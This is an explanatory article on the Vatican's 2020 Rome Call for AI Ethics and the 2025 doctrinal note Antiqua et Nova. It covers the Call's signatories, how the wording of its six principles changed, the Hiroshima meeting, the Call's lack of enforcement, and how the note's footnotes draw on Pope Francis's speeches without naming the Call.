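# Antiqua et Nova and the Rome Call for AI Ethics

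## What is the Rome Call for AI Ethics, and what is Antiqua et Nova?

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is a short, voluntary pledge on artificial intelligence that companies and governments can sign. A Vatican academy, Microsoft, IBM, a United Nations agency and the Italian government first signed it in Rome on 28 February 2020. *Antiqua et Nova*, dated 28 January 2025, is a Vatican doctrinal note on how artificial intelligence relates to human intelligence. Both texts came out of Rome under Pope Francis and use human dignity as the standard for judging AI. But the note is Church teaching rather than a sequel to the Call, and it does not mention the Call by name.

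The Holy See is the central government of the Catholic Church, headed by the pope, and its departments are called dicasteries. Two of them issued the note *Antiqua et Nova*. A dicastery's note has less authority than an encyclical, a formal teaching letter from the pope himself. Francis's successor, Leo XIV, issued an encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. The Pontifical Academy for Life, which conceived the Rome Call, is only an advisory body on bioethics and related questions. The RenAIssance Foundation, a Vatican foundation tasked with spreading the Call, has helped the academy since April 2021.

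Catholic social teaching, the Church's doctrine on society, is based on human dignity, the common good, solidarity and subsidiarity (the rule that decisions belong at the lowest suitable level). Human dignity rests on the biblical teaching that God created human beings in his own image, so a person's worth does not depend on what they can do.

### How the Call came about

The Academy's older subjects were abortion, euthanasia and stem cells. Three days before the signing, its president, Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, described its move to technology in the Holy See Press Office's *Press Conference for the presentation of the Workshop and Assembly* (2020). The Academy had studied human life in the technological era in 2017 and the ethics of robots in 2019, before turning to AI. Paglia added that "those directly concerned" had invited it into the field.

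Microsoft was involved early. Its president, Brad Smith, met Francis for half an hour in February 2019, the Jesuit magazine America (2019) reported. He and Paglia told the pope that they would sponsor a prize for the best doctoral thesis on AI and ethics, which the winner would present at the Academy's assembly a year later. The Academy then drafted the Call. According to *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* (McCormick, 2020), Microsoft hosted the Academy's representatives during the drafting and gave them feedback. The company therefore had a chance to comment on its obligations before it accepted them, though that does not make the Call Microsoft's text.

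The Rome Call is best understood as a joint declaration with a Vatican sponsor and no doctrinal force, although the Vatican's *Pontifical Academy for Life* page lists it among the Academy's documents. Paglia told the press that it was not an official Academy text but a set of shared commitments the Academy was proposing, and denied that it came with any exclusive partnership with industry. Cory Andrew Labrecque, a theologian and Academy member who attended the signing, repeats the point in AI and Faith's *The Rome Call for AI Ethics* and adds that the text went to the Holy See's Secretary of State for approval.

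The signing came at the close of the Academy's general assembly, in an auditorium near Saint Peter's, days before Italy went into its first national quarantine. The day's press release, Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022), names five first signatories:

- Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, president, for the Pontifical Academy for Life
- Brad Smith, president, for Microsoft
- John Kelly III, executive vice president, for IBM
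- Qu Dongyu, director-general, for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO)
- Paola Pisano, minister of innovation, for the Italian government

Kahn (2020), in *In A.I., what would Jesus do?*, listed David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, among the signatories and left out Pisano. According to the press release, which is the better authority on this, Sassoli only took part in the ceremony. Many others have signed the Rome Call since.

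Francis did not sign the Call himself. He was ill that day, and Paglia read out his speech. FAO's *Harnessing AI's transformative power to make food systems more efficient* (2020) describes the Call as "endorsed by Pope Francis"; the relevant endorsement is that speech.

### The signing-day address and algorethics

In *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly*, Francis (2020) spoke mostly about what digital technology does to people, and placed AI at the heart of an "epochal change". He argued that important decisions in medicine, the economy and social life now combine human will with algorithmic inputs, which makes it harder to tell what each contributed. Algorithms extract data from the traces people leave online, often without their knowledge, and those who hold the data can steer habits for commercial or political ends. Knowledge and wealth become concentrated among a few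 people. He nonetheless called the new technologies a gift from God. He warned that tools are not neutral, and that it is not enough to trust the moral sense of researchers and developers. Society needs intermediate bodies that can speak for users and educators.

He spoke warmly but briefly about the Call itself. He first said that the digital age needs fresh thinking about rights and duties, with human rights as common ground between different worldviews. He then described the Call as "an important step in this direction" and named its three coordinates as ethics, education and law.

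He said more about algorethics, or "algor-ethics", the Call's word for building ethical principles into AI from the design stage. Paolo Benanti, a friar and member of the Academy, coined the term in 2018, according to the Rome Call website. Francis was using it by November 2019, when he asked computer engineers to promote algorethics as a new field of ethics. The Holy See Press Office published that address as *Udienza ai partecipanti al Convegno "Promoting Digital Child Dignity"* (2019).

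The two men meant somewhat different things by it. At the press conference before the signing, Benanti described something close to an engineering project. He said that machines choose on the basis of numerical values, so ethical values must also enter the algorithm as numbers, and judgements of good and bad must become computable. Francis spoke of a discipline that would secure "competent and shared review" of how people bring technology into their relationships, and of a bridge over which the principles of Catholic social teaching could pass into digital systems. The difference is large for a company. It could set up a review board within months, but turning fairness or dignity into a number is harder, because somebody must first decide what the number should measure.

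Paglia's own speech at the ceremony was closer to Francis's idea. The archbishop argued that ethics should accompany the whole production cycle, starting with the choice of projects to invest in (Paglia, 2020, in *2020 General Assembly of The Pontifical Academy for Life*). He said that turning to ethical principles once a product is finished and boxed is "almost useless".

### What the text contains

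The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) takes its moral basis from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in 1948. Paglia compared the two at the signing, saying that the Declaration followed the devastation of a world war and that this time people should act before the damage is done. The Call borrows the phrase "human family" from the Declaration's preamble, restates its first article (all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights) and quotes the second article's list of forbidden grounds of discrimination, such as race, sex, language and religion. It does not mention God, scripture or the Church, so a software company or a UN agency could sign it without professing a religious belief.

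After an introduction, the text has three parts, which the signatories call impact areas. The first, ethics, sets three requirements for technical progress: it must include every human being, serve the good of each person and of all, and care for the planet. The last requirement covers the use of AI for sustainable food systems, which is FAO's field. This part also has two more concrete rules. People must know when they are dealing with a machine, and nobody may use AI to exploit people, especially the most vulnerable.

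The second area, education, concerns schools and governments more than the makers of AI. The Rome Call demands curricula that join the humanities to science and technology, and lifelong learning that extends to the elderly. Elderly people must also have offline services during the digital transition, and people with disabilities should get AI tools that help them learn and live more independently. The signatories want schools to teach the social and ethical effects of AI as well as digital skills.

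The Call comes closest to law in its third area, rights. It proposes a "duty of explanation", under which people should be able to understand an algorithm's purpose and objectives as well as the criteria by which it decides. A lender that lists the factors behind a refusal has explained its criteria, but the applicant may still not know whether the system exists to predict default or to maximise the lender's profit. The Call says only that it will be essential "to consider some form of" this duty, but adds more firmly that these systems must be able to give individuals information about the logic behind their decisions.

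The Call's wording on regulation is just as careful. It describes legal rules as indispensable "in some cases" and says new forms of regulation "must be encouraged", especially for technologies that carry a higher risk to human rights, with facial recognition as the only example. It does not propose a ban, a risk threshold or a regulator. Nor does it explicitly prohibit facial recognition in government surveillance, algorithms in criminal justice or autonomous weapons. Kahn noted at the time that campaigners had faulted earlier AI charters for avoiding these prohibitions.

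The Rome Call's section on rights ends by demanding ethics by design, which means that developers start from an "algor-ethical" vision when they begin developing each algorithm. Politicians, international organisations, researchers and non-governmental organisations should reach a consensus on which ethical principles to build in. The Rome Call then lists six principles.

### The six principles, in two wordings

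The principles now circulate in two versions. The first is the one signed in 2020, and the second is on the Rome Call website, on the page *The call*.

| Principle | Text of 2020 | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | "in principle, AI systems must be explainable" | "AI systems must be understandable to all" |
| Inclusion | Consider the needs of all human beings, so that everyone can benefit and develop | No discrimination against anyone, because every human being has equal dignity |
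| Responsibility (on the website, "Accountability") | Those who design and deploy AI must proceed with responsibility and transparency | "there must always be someone who takes responsibility for what a machine does" |
| Impartiality | "do not create or act according to bias", so as to safeguard fairness and dignity | "AI systems must not follow or create biases" |
| Reliability | "AI systems must be able to work reliably" | "AI must be reliable" |
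| Security and privacy | Work securely and respect the privacy of users | Be secure and respect the privacy of users |

**Transparency** would oblige a hospital, for example, to be able to explain why its software sent one patient home and kept another. Kahn asked whether a system must be explainable to its creators, its users or the people it affects. The 2020 text doesn't specify, but the website says to all. Taken literally, that is a very demanding standard, and the strongest systems would be the first to fail it, since Benanti himself had told the press in 2020 that the most efficient algorithms are the ones people understand least. Kahn reported that some researchers feared even the milder 2020 requirement would delay useful applications in medicine, although the words "in principle" had left room for such cases.

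The website's version of **inclusion**, by contrast, is narrower than the older one. The older version is a positive duty to make sure everyone can benefit, so the developer of a speech recogniser would have to make it work for people with regional accents or speech impairments. The website's version only requires the developer to avoid discriminating, which overlaps with impartiality.

The principle of **responsibility** changed most. In 2020 it meant that designers and deployers should work responsibly. A careful firm could meet that standard and still have nobody to answer for the harm after an accident. The website's sentence closes this gap, at least in principle. To meet it, the operator of a self-driving taxi would need to name in advance a person or company that answers for what the car does, including behaviour that the car learned from data and no engineer intended. Neither version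 specifies whether answering involves an explanation, compensation or a penalty.

**Impartiality** in practice means testing a system's results for each group separately. A hiring program that learns from a firm's past decisions will tend to repeat any prejudice in them. Measures of fairness can conflict, however. If two groups of borrowers repay at different rates, a bank whose predictions are better than chance cannot give the groups both equal approval rates and equal error rates. The Call does not specify whether being unbiased requires equal approval rates or equal error rates.

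**Reliability** would require developers to show that a system still works under conditions unlike those of its training, for instance that a medical scanner's software works on another hospital's machines. Kahn observed that researchers disagree about the standard for measuring this. Neither wording gives a standard, and the website's four-word version is nearly circular.

**Security and privacy** covers defence against attack as well as the handling of personal data. Both versions protect the privacy of "users". This is an odd choice in a document that singles out facial recognition, because the user of a camera system is the police force or shop that runs it, not the passers-by whose faces it scans.

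It is only partly clear when the second wording arose. It was in print by 2022, the date a library record gives for the RenAIssance Foundation's twelve-page brochure, *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2022). Another catalogue entry, Paglia, Smith and colleagues' *About Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020), preserves the brochure's original web address, which points to a folder for March 2022. The brochure, which the foundation published with the Pontifical Academy for Life, reprints the 2020 text unchanged and gives the short version on a closing page, so the new wording began as a summary beside the original, not as an amendment to it. The brochure still has "Responsibility" where the website has "Accountability". Neither the brochure nor the website gives a reason for the rewording, and there seems to be no explanation on public record.

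The website's summary of the Rome Call is stricter on transparency and responsibility than the text Microsoft and IBM signed, though the changes may only reflect an editor's wish for shorter sentences. The website also says that signatories commit to comply with the principles as they appear there.

Kahn expected critics to describe the Rome Call as vague and point out that it lacked any means of enforcement. Pope Leo XIV has since made a point close to the second criticism. In October 2026, he told a meeting organised by the Academy that many of the ethical principles for AI are already known, and that the world now needs institutions able to put them into practice, with shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, 2026).

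### The note of January 2025

*Antiqua et Nova* has more conventional Vatican origins. The Vatican's doctrinal office, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, issued it jointly with the Dicastery for Culture and Education. Their heads, Cardinals Víctor Manuel Fernández and José Tolentino de Mendonça, signed it with two of the dicasteries' secretaries, and Francis approved it on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication. It is dated 28 January, the feast of Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian whose work it draws on for much of its account of the mind. The title, "ancient and new", alludes to a verse in Matthew's Gospel. The ethicist Alexander Filipović points out that Matthew puts the new first, whereas the note starts from tradition and looks at the new through it (Filipović, in *Antiqua et nova*).

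Antiqua et Nova is addressed first to "those entrusted with transmitting the faith", including parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, and then to a wider public that wants technology to serve the human person and the common good (paragraph 5). Developers, owners, operators and regulators of AI come later, in paragraph 43, which says they should judge their work by human dignity.

The note has 117 numbered paragraphs in six chapters. It opens with an introduction (1–6) and a short history and description of AI (7–12). A long chapter on intelligence in philosophy and theology (13–35) ends with the limits of machines. The next chapter (36–48) sets out the ethical framework, covering who bears responsibility and how to weigh the ends and means of a technology. Half of the note (49–107) addresses specific questions about society, human relationships, the economy and labour, healthcare, education,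 misinformation and deepfakes, privacy and surveillance, the environment, warfare, and the relationship with God, where the danger is idolatry. The concluding reflections (108–117) are about wisdom.

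## Who has signed the Rome Call, and what does signing commit them to?

The first five signatories joined the Rome Call in 2020. Universities, religious leaders and three more large technology companies have signed since. Organisations that join promise to apply its principles and report on what they do. The joining conditions do not specify anyone to check those reports or any penalty for breaking the promise.

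| Date | New signatories | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| 26–27 October 2022 | Eight universities | Their representatives, at the University of Notre Dame |
| 10 January 2023 | Jewish and Muslim leaders | Rabbi Eliezer Simcha Weisz and Sheikh Al-Mahfoudh bin Bayyah |
| 24 April 2024 | Cisco | Chuck Robbins, chair and chief executive |
| 30 April 2024 | Church of England | Justin Welby, Archbishop of Canterbury |
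| 10 July 2024 | Leaders of Asian and other religions | Sixteen signatories, in Hiroshima |
| 13 June 2025 | Qualcomm | Cristiano Amon, president and chief executive |
| 27 October 2025 | Salesforce | Sabastian Niles, president and chief legal officer |

The RenAIssance Foundation recruits signatories to the Rome Call. Francis established it on 12 April 2021 as a non-profit with legal standing under Church law, according to the Vatican's *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024). It also supports ethical reflection on new technologies and seeks partners among states, universities and companies. The foundation is closely tied to the Pontifical Academy for Life, where it has its offices. Renzo Pegoraro, who succeeded Paglia, is president of both bodies, and the priest Andrea Ciucci is their secretary-general. Paolo Benanti is the foundation's scientific director.

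### Universities, churches and companies

The Academy, IBM and the University of Notre Dame organised the university summit. Representatives of 36 universities came, but only eight universities signed, according to the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics*. The eight were Notre Dame, the University of Florida, Schiller International University, the University of Navarra in Spain, the Catholic University of Croatia, SWPS University in Poland, the University of Johannesburg and Chuo University in Japan. Participants proposed sharing a catalogue of courses, pooling resources, and jointly pressing accrediting bodies to make AI ethics a required subject. Universities are well placed to carry out the Call's section on education because they largely write their own curricula.

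The Jewish and Muslim leaders signed at the Vatican. The foundation ran the event with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, an interfaith body in the United Arab Emirates, and the interfaith commission of Israel's Chief Rabbinate. The RenAIssance Foundation (2023) reported that Microsoft and IBM took part and that Paglia spoke of brotherhood and peace "even in the field of technology". The two new signatories, shown beside Paglia in Catholic News Service's *North Star* (2023), were Sheikh Al-Mahfoudh, the Forum's secretary-general, and Weisz, a member of the Chief Rabbinate's council. The press release, which survives as FAO's *AI Ethics* (2023), nevertheless announced an appeal by "the three Abrahamic religions".

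Welby signed the Call at the Academy's headquarters. According to Light of Truth, he said that advances in AI "cannot be the sole property of its developers", and that God created every human being "not for profit or productivity". The Call does not mention God, so Welby gave his own religious reasons for supporting it.

Cisco builds networks, Qualcomm designs chips and Salesforce sells business software, including AI agents. Robbins said the principles "align with Cisco's core belief" that technology must rest on trust. In the RenAIssance Foundation's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025), Niles spoke of deepening a commitment Salesforce already had. Neither man named a product or practice that his company would change. Paglia similarly described Qualcomm's signature as strengthening an "alignment" between the company's corporate responsibility and the Call, according to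 the RenAIssance Foundation's *Qualcomm Signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025).

### The Hiroshima meeting

The AI Ethics for Peace meeting of 9–10 July 2024 brought the religions of Asia into the Call. The Academy, Religions for Peace Japan, the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace and the Chief Rabbinate's interfaith commission organised it. That May, Paglia and Sheikh Al-Mahfoudh had discussed extending the Call to all religions and "human philosophies", according to the Emirati news agency WAM's *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace discusses preparations for conference on AI* (2024).

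The organisers chose Hiroshima because no other city is such a powerful reminder of destructive technology, according to the Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024). WAM also linked the conference to the Hiroshima AI Process, an initiative of the G7 governments, but the Vatican's releases mention only the bomb and the search for peace.

Scientists, company executives and officials spoke on the first day. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, said the Call "embodies the spirit needed for global AI governance". The second day's programme began with a survivor's testimony and a walk to the cenotaph for the victims. The religious leaders then signed in the Peace Memorial Park. AFP's *Eastern religions join call for ethical AI* (2024) describes a moment's silence before the ruined dome that commemorates the 140,000 dead.

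The Vatican's closing release counted eleven world religions, sixteen new signatories, thirteen nations and more than 150 participants. It names Buddhism, Hinduism, Zoroastrianism and the Bahá'í faith, along with Christians, Jews and Muslims. The Japanese organiser's version, Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), omits Zoroastrianism and adds Shinto, Confucianism and Sikhism. Together, the lists name ten traditions, but both end with "and many other", so neither identifies the eleventh. AFP reported that the signatories included the president of the World Fellowship of Buddhists, leaders of Shinto sects and the secretary-general of the Bahá'í International Community.

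Paglia read out a message from Francis, much of which came from the pope's address to the G7 leaders a month before. Francis argued that a machine can make a technical choice among possibilities, using fixed criteria or statistical inference, but only a human being can decide, because a decision takes practical wisdom. He wanted people to keep proper control over the choices of AI programs. He also called for an eventual ban on lethal autonomous weapons: "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being". The Rome Call contains no such ban. The full text of the message is in L'Osservatore Romano's *Safeguarding human dignity in this new era of machines* (2024).

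Two further documents came out of the meeting. Benanti presented the Hiroshima Addendum, which applies the six principles to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video. In the text on Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum* page, transparency and accountability change most:

- **Transparency** now means that every user must be able to recognise machine-made content immediately, however lifelike it is. In 2020 it meant that a system should be explainable. A labelled fake video can still come from a model nobody understands, so the new requirement does not cover the old one.
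- **Accountability** now concerns the origin of content. The Addendum seeks standards to certify the source of images, video and audio, and a reliable method for tracing their history. A newspaper could then check whether footage of an explosion came from a camera or a model.

The Addendum also extends inclusion to the world's cultures, traditions and languages. It asks developers, suppliers and users to consider the technology's long-term environmental and social effects, but sets no technical standard of its own.

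The Addendum's status is uncertain. The advance programme, also issued as the Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024), said that the Addendum "will become an integral part" of the Call. But the Salesforce announcement, fifteen months later, described what signatories commit to without mentioning it. A 2024 text also probably can't bind a company that signed in 2020 unless the company agreed to the addition.

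On the second day the organisers presented the Hiroshima Appeal, which is much more political. Religion News Service's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* (2024) credits Benanti with presenting the Appeal, but according to releases from the Vatican, one of the organisers, he presented the Addendum. Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace Hiroshima Appeal* calls for an immediate end to all armed conflicts, the total abolition of nuclear weapons, and a worldwide commitment not to use AI to harm or destroy life. It warns of weapons that attack without human judgement and of the danger that AI could decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

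The Appeal bases these demands on the Golden Rule, shared by many religions, that people should not do to others what they would not want done to themselves. Its opening mentions business representatives among those calling for responsible AI. But the Appeal is a separate document, and an organisation does not sign it by signing the Rome Call.

### The claim to represent most people

The closing release cited the Pew Research Center's figure that 85 percent of the world's population identifies with a religious tradition. According to the release, leaders of all major religions had signed the Call, which made it "representative of most people on the planet".

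Pew's figure counts everyone who identifies with a religion, including people who have never heard of the Rome Call, disagree with it, or don't accept the authority of the leader who signed, so the release is wrong to treat it as a measure of support. The release cites no survey of what believers think about AI. Buddhism and Hinduism have no single head who could sign for every follower. Welby signed for the Church of England, which is one church within the Anglican Communion and a small part of Protestantism. The Catholic Church does have a single head, but the president of an advisory academy signed the Call instead.

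The signatures are better evidence about the leaders. Senior figures from very different traditions found the text acceptable, and they can now use it when they raise AI with their own communities. Ciucci told Religion News Service that it was not easy to get Muslim and Jewish representatives to sit at the same table. He said that religions discussing theology would "never get out of it alive", but could all sit down together to do something for humanity. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, said that the document is not written from the standpoint of one religion. This is how the Call attracted such a range of signatories, but it also means that their agreement doesn't extend far beyond a page or two of general principles.

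### What an organisation takes on by signing

In the signed text, the sponsors only "express their desire to work together" to promote algorethics. Later descriptions are firmer. The Vatican's Cisco release says that signatories "commit to follow" what the principles dictate. In the preface that Religions for Peace Japan prints with the Call, they commit "to request" AI that serves every person, which is a much weaker promise than committing to build it.

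The most practical account is on the RenAIssance Foundation's *Join Us* page. The foundation looks for organisations that

- have the size, credibility and impact to give AI ethics "a decisive acceleration" in fields such as health, education, research or food safety
- can lead the international debate by advocating the principles
- have shown through concrete actions over time that they want to invest in AI ethics
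- have not adopted policies or taken actions incompatible with the principles.

An organisation that joins the Rome Call must make concrete commitments to apply its principles. It must also promote them in its own field, give the Call visibility, and commit to reporting its initiatives transparently. It should involve partners in its field as potential signatories. In return, it gets official membership, a place in a network of like-minded organisations, and a mention on the Call's website.

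Two of these four duties are publicity for the Call. The other two could have real effects, but the page leaves them almost entirely to the signatory. It does not state how specific a commitment must be, who receives the reports, how often they are due or whether the public can read them. A hospital group could plausibly claim to have made a concrete commitment whether it promised to test its diagnostic software on every ethnic group it treats and publish the error rates, or only to hold a staff seminar.

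The page describes no outside audit, complaints procedure or process for removing a member. The condition about incompatible policies applies to an organisation's record when it joins, and nothing on the page explains what happens if its conduct changes later. None of the news items on the Call's front page in December 2026 is about a refusal or removal.

IBM has published something close to a report. On the day of the Hiroshima signing, IBM (2024) renewed its commitment to the Call and listed its work on AI ethics: principles of trust and transparency, an internal ethics board, tools for governing AI and data, and the AI Alliance, a group of more than a hundred organisations that promotes open-source AI. But IBM introduced its principles in 2018, two years before it signed, so the Call cannot have caused them. The list also doesn't state how far IBM's systems meet each of the Call's six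 principles. In a longer account of Hiroshima, IBM adds that Stanford researchers had recognised its Granite language model as one of the most transparent major models. That judgement came from outside the company, but it covered only the transparency of one model, not compliance with the Call.

Qualcomm has its own list of responsible AI principles and lists its signing of the Call under news. It has worked on technology that certifies the source and history of media, which is what the Hiroshima Addendum calls for, but it presents this work as a way of putting its own principles into action. The Call's influence is generally hard to judge because its principles overlap so much with company policy that a signatory's good conduct may not be a result of signing.

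### The criticism and the promoters' answer

In 2020, Kahn expected complaints that the Call was vague and lacked enforcement, and also pointed to a gap in the companies' assurances. John Kelly of IBM said that his company did not hand its technology to "anyone who will pay for it". Microsoft said that it would never sell facial recognition for government surveillance. But both companies rent out computing power that customers use to run their own AI, and neither had said whether it would police those uses. Microsoft had just won a large Pentagon cloud contract, and Kahn doubted that work such as targeted killing by drone would be consistent with the Vatican's principles. The Call assigns duties to "those who design and deploy" AI, and a company that only rents out the computers can argue that it does neither.

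The promoters answer that the Call is meant to lead to practice. When Salesforce signed, Pegoraro said that the task was not just to state "abstract ethical principles" but to translate ethics into the development of AI, and that large companies have the resources to find concrete solutions. Ciucci, by contrast, presents the Call in the RenAIssance Foundation's *Peace and AI* (2026) as a method of dialogue as well as a statement of principles, and argues that universities, religious communities and technology companies need places to engage with one another. By Ciucci's standard, the Call has had some success, since it brought Microsoft, rabbis and Shinto leaders to the same meeting. Whether it has achieved Pegoraro's aim is harder to assess without reports that outsiders can compare. Under either account, the Call still lacks a means of enforcement.

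### Signatories and partners in late 2026

Kahn noted that Facebook, Google and Amazon were not among the signatories in 2020. When Salesforce joined, the RenAIssance Foundation listed Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as the technology leaders that had already signed. That list does not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Facebook's parent company, Meta, and in December 2026 Salesforce was still the latest signing on the foundation's front page. Meta does belong to IBM's AI Alliance, but this is a separate commitment. The absence of leading model developers matters because a signatory that builds a product on another company's model may be unable to explain how the model works or what data shaped it.

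Smaller organisations have continued to join. The RenAIssance Foundation added the Ursuline Academy of Dallas, a girls' school, to its civil society list in November 2025 and the Arrupe Virtual Learning Institute in December. The Imam Mahdi Association of Marjaeya and the Roya Institute for Global Justice followed in January 2026. The foundation seems to apply its condition about size loosely, since a single school is unlikely to give AI ethics "a decisive acceleration". Individuals can also endorse the Call, and most of those listed on the foundation's *Endorsers* page are academics.

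The foundation and the Academy also made two partnership agreements in 2026, which are not new signatures of the Rome Call. One, with the UN's University for Peace, came into force on 1 February 2026 for three years, and Ciucci presented it in Rome on 14 March. It covers postgraduate teaching, conferences, staff and student exchanges, and joint publications. Later agreements will set the details of each programme. Ciucci also announced a master's programme on peace, AI, ethics and interreligious dialogue.

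The Academy signed the other agreement with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace on 16 November 2026, after talks at the Vatican that WAM's *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life discuss cooperation* (2026) reported in June. The agreement makes interreligious dialogue central to their work on AI. The two bodies already had a 2023 memorandum on ethical issues in research and development, which Asharq Al-Awsat reported when Paglia visited Abu Dhabi. The Forum had also helped to organise the 2023 Vatican signing and the Hiroshima meeting.

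## What does Antiqua et Nova share with the Rome Call?

*Antiqua et Nova* includes some version of each of the Rome Call's six principles and repeats the Call's demands on disclosure, regulation, education and work. Yet it never names the Call or algorethics in its 117 paragraphs and 215 footnotes. Pope Francis connects the two documents. The note draws heavily on his speeches and cites two in which he praised the Call.

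### The citations of Francis's speeches

The most direct link is the signing-day address, which the Vatican (2025) cites in four of the note's footnotes:

- Footnote 2 gives the source of Francis's phrase "epochal change" (paragraph 4).
- Footnote 68 supports the statement that human rights are "an important point of convergence in the search for common ground" (34).
- Footnote 87 supports the statement that technologies "shape the world and engage consciences on the level of values" (41).
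- Footnote 108 supports the rule that nobody may violate human dignity or the common good for the sake of efficiency (54). The address has no sentence in those words. The drafters probably had in mind its objection to judging human life by "functional performance and sustainable costs".

Footnote 68 is the most revealing. In the address it cites, Francis discussed algorethics, then gave the sentence on human rights, and three sentences later praised the Call. *Antiqua et Nova* uses the sentence on human rights but leaves out the discussion of algorethics and the praise for the Call. In January 2023, Francis told the Call's signatories that it could be "a useful tool for a common dialogue among all" and then quoted the same sentence on human rights (Francis (2023), in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Rome Call" Meeting*). The footnote does not cite this second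 speech.

*Antiqua et Nova* cites Francis's speech to the G7 leaders in fourteen footnotes but again leaves out his remarks on the Call. Francis named the Call twice in the speech, as printed in the Vatican's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024). He argued that people who cannot agree on a single set of global values can still find shared principles for resolving dilemmas, and said the Call was created for this reason. Footnote 86 quotes a passage from shortly before these remarks, about how a technology always includes the worldview of its inventors. Footnote 128 quotes a passage from shortly after them, about not allowing AI to reinforce the "technocratic paradigm", his term for the belief that technology alone can solve every problem.

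Footnote 94 comes closest to the Call's content. It quotes Francis (2023), in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"*, a speech to an annual meeting of technologists and Church representatives in Rome. Francis was pleased that "a consensus has emerged" on the need for developers to respect "inclusion, transparency, security, equity, privacy and reliability". Five of those six words are in the Call's list of principles, and equity is close to impartiality. Only the Call's principle of responsibility is missing from the quotation, but the footnote is attached to paragraph 46, which requires accountability.

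That speech does not name the Call either. Francis had met the signatories eleven weeks earlier, so he may well have had their list in mind, but he spoke of a general consensus, and his words could have come from many other charters. He was also less confident than the footnote suggests, warning in his next paragraph that reaching a consensus in these areas "will be no easy task", given the world's variety of political systems, cultures and religious beliefs.

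### Why the note does not name the Call

*Antiqua et Nova* gives no reason for leaving out the Call, so any explanation is an inference. Its footnotes are not limited to Church teaching, which weakens the simplest explanation, that doctrinal texts cite doctrine. Most of them refer to scripture, popes, councils and theologians, but the note also quotes a UNESCO guide to generative AI in education (footnote 152) and an interim report by the UN's advisory body on AI (footnote 173), and it cites the computing pioneer Alan Turing and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. It twice recommends a 2024 book, *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, by a research group within the Dicastery for Culture and Education.

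Antiqua et Nova does, however, use these outside sources for modest purposes. It cites the UNESCO guide to support a worry about students who write without thinking, and the UN report to support a list of ways AI might help with climate change. It does not cite any AI ethics charter as a moral authority. Paragraph 38 mentions scientists, technologists and professional associations who call for ethical reflection, but names none of them. Antiqua et Nova seems to treat the Call the same way it treats every other charter.

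Ownership may also help explain why Antiqua et Nova does not cite the Call. An interviewee told the Spanish-language Periódico Avenida in 2025 that the Holy See promotes the Call but that it belongs to its signatories, and that the note is meant especially for education. Citing the Call would have given doctrinal weight to a text that partly belongs to Microsoft and IBM, which would have been awkward in a note that warns about AI power "in the hands of a few powerful companies" (53).

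The most likely explanation is that the drafters were compiling Francis's teaching and preferred to use his own words. This fits Filipović's description of the note as a summary of earlier statements by the pope and Vatican authorities. But it doesn't explain why they also left out "algorethics", which Francis had presented to the G7 as his own term.

Some commentators still place the two texts in a single line of development. Word on Fire's *The Vatican's AI Ethics Trajectory* (2025) describes a "transition" from the Call to the note, which it calls "a significant refinement", and does not mention the omission. Commonweal includes Francis's welcome for the Call in its account of the years before the note. These accounts have the order of events right, but the drafters never present the note as the Call's successor.

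### The six principles compared

Paragraph 46 is the closest parallel to the Call's list of principles, and two of its sentences cover every principle except inclusion. In the first, where AI helps people make decisions, the dicasteries want its algorithms to be "trustworthy, secure, robust enough to handle inconsistencies, and transparent in their operation", so as to reduce bias and unintended side effects. In the second, they ask for regulation that holds all legal entities accountable, with safeguards for transparency and privacy.

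| Principle in the Call | Paragraphs in the note | What the note asks for | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 44–46 | Algorithms that are transparent in their operation | Close, but without a duty to explain decisions to individuals |
| Inclusion | 51–52, 76 | AI that counters exclusion instead of widening the digital divide | Close in aim, loose as an instruction to developers |
| Responsibility | 44, 46 | Human decision-makers who are ultimately responsible, and accountability at each stage | Close, and stricter than the 2020 text |
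| Impartiality | 46, 75, 94 | Less bias in algorithms, particularly in healthcare | Close on bias, loose on social scoring |
| Reliability | 46, 86 | Robust algorithms; truthful and accurate information | Close in 46, loose in 86 |
| Security and privacy | 46, 90–94 | Secure algorithms; protection from surveillance | Close on privacy, thin on security |

The two documents agree most closely on responsibility, especially in the later wording on the Call's website, which says that someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does. Antiqua et Nova argues for much the same rule in paragraph 44. Only persons can be fully the moral cause of something, so it must be possible to identify who is responsible for an AI process. Deep neural networks make this difficult because people cannot easily follow how the system reached its answer, and harmful results may take years to appear. The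 dicasteries therefore want accountability at each stage of a decision, with ultimate responsibility resting on the humans who make it.

Paragraph 46 of Antiqua et Nova extends responsibility to users. A doctor who follows a program's advice, for instance, remains responsible for the power she has delegated to it. The reference to "all legal entities" also covers, more clearly than the Call does, firms that only rent out computing power.

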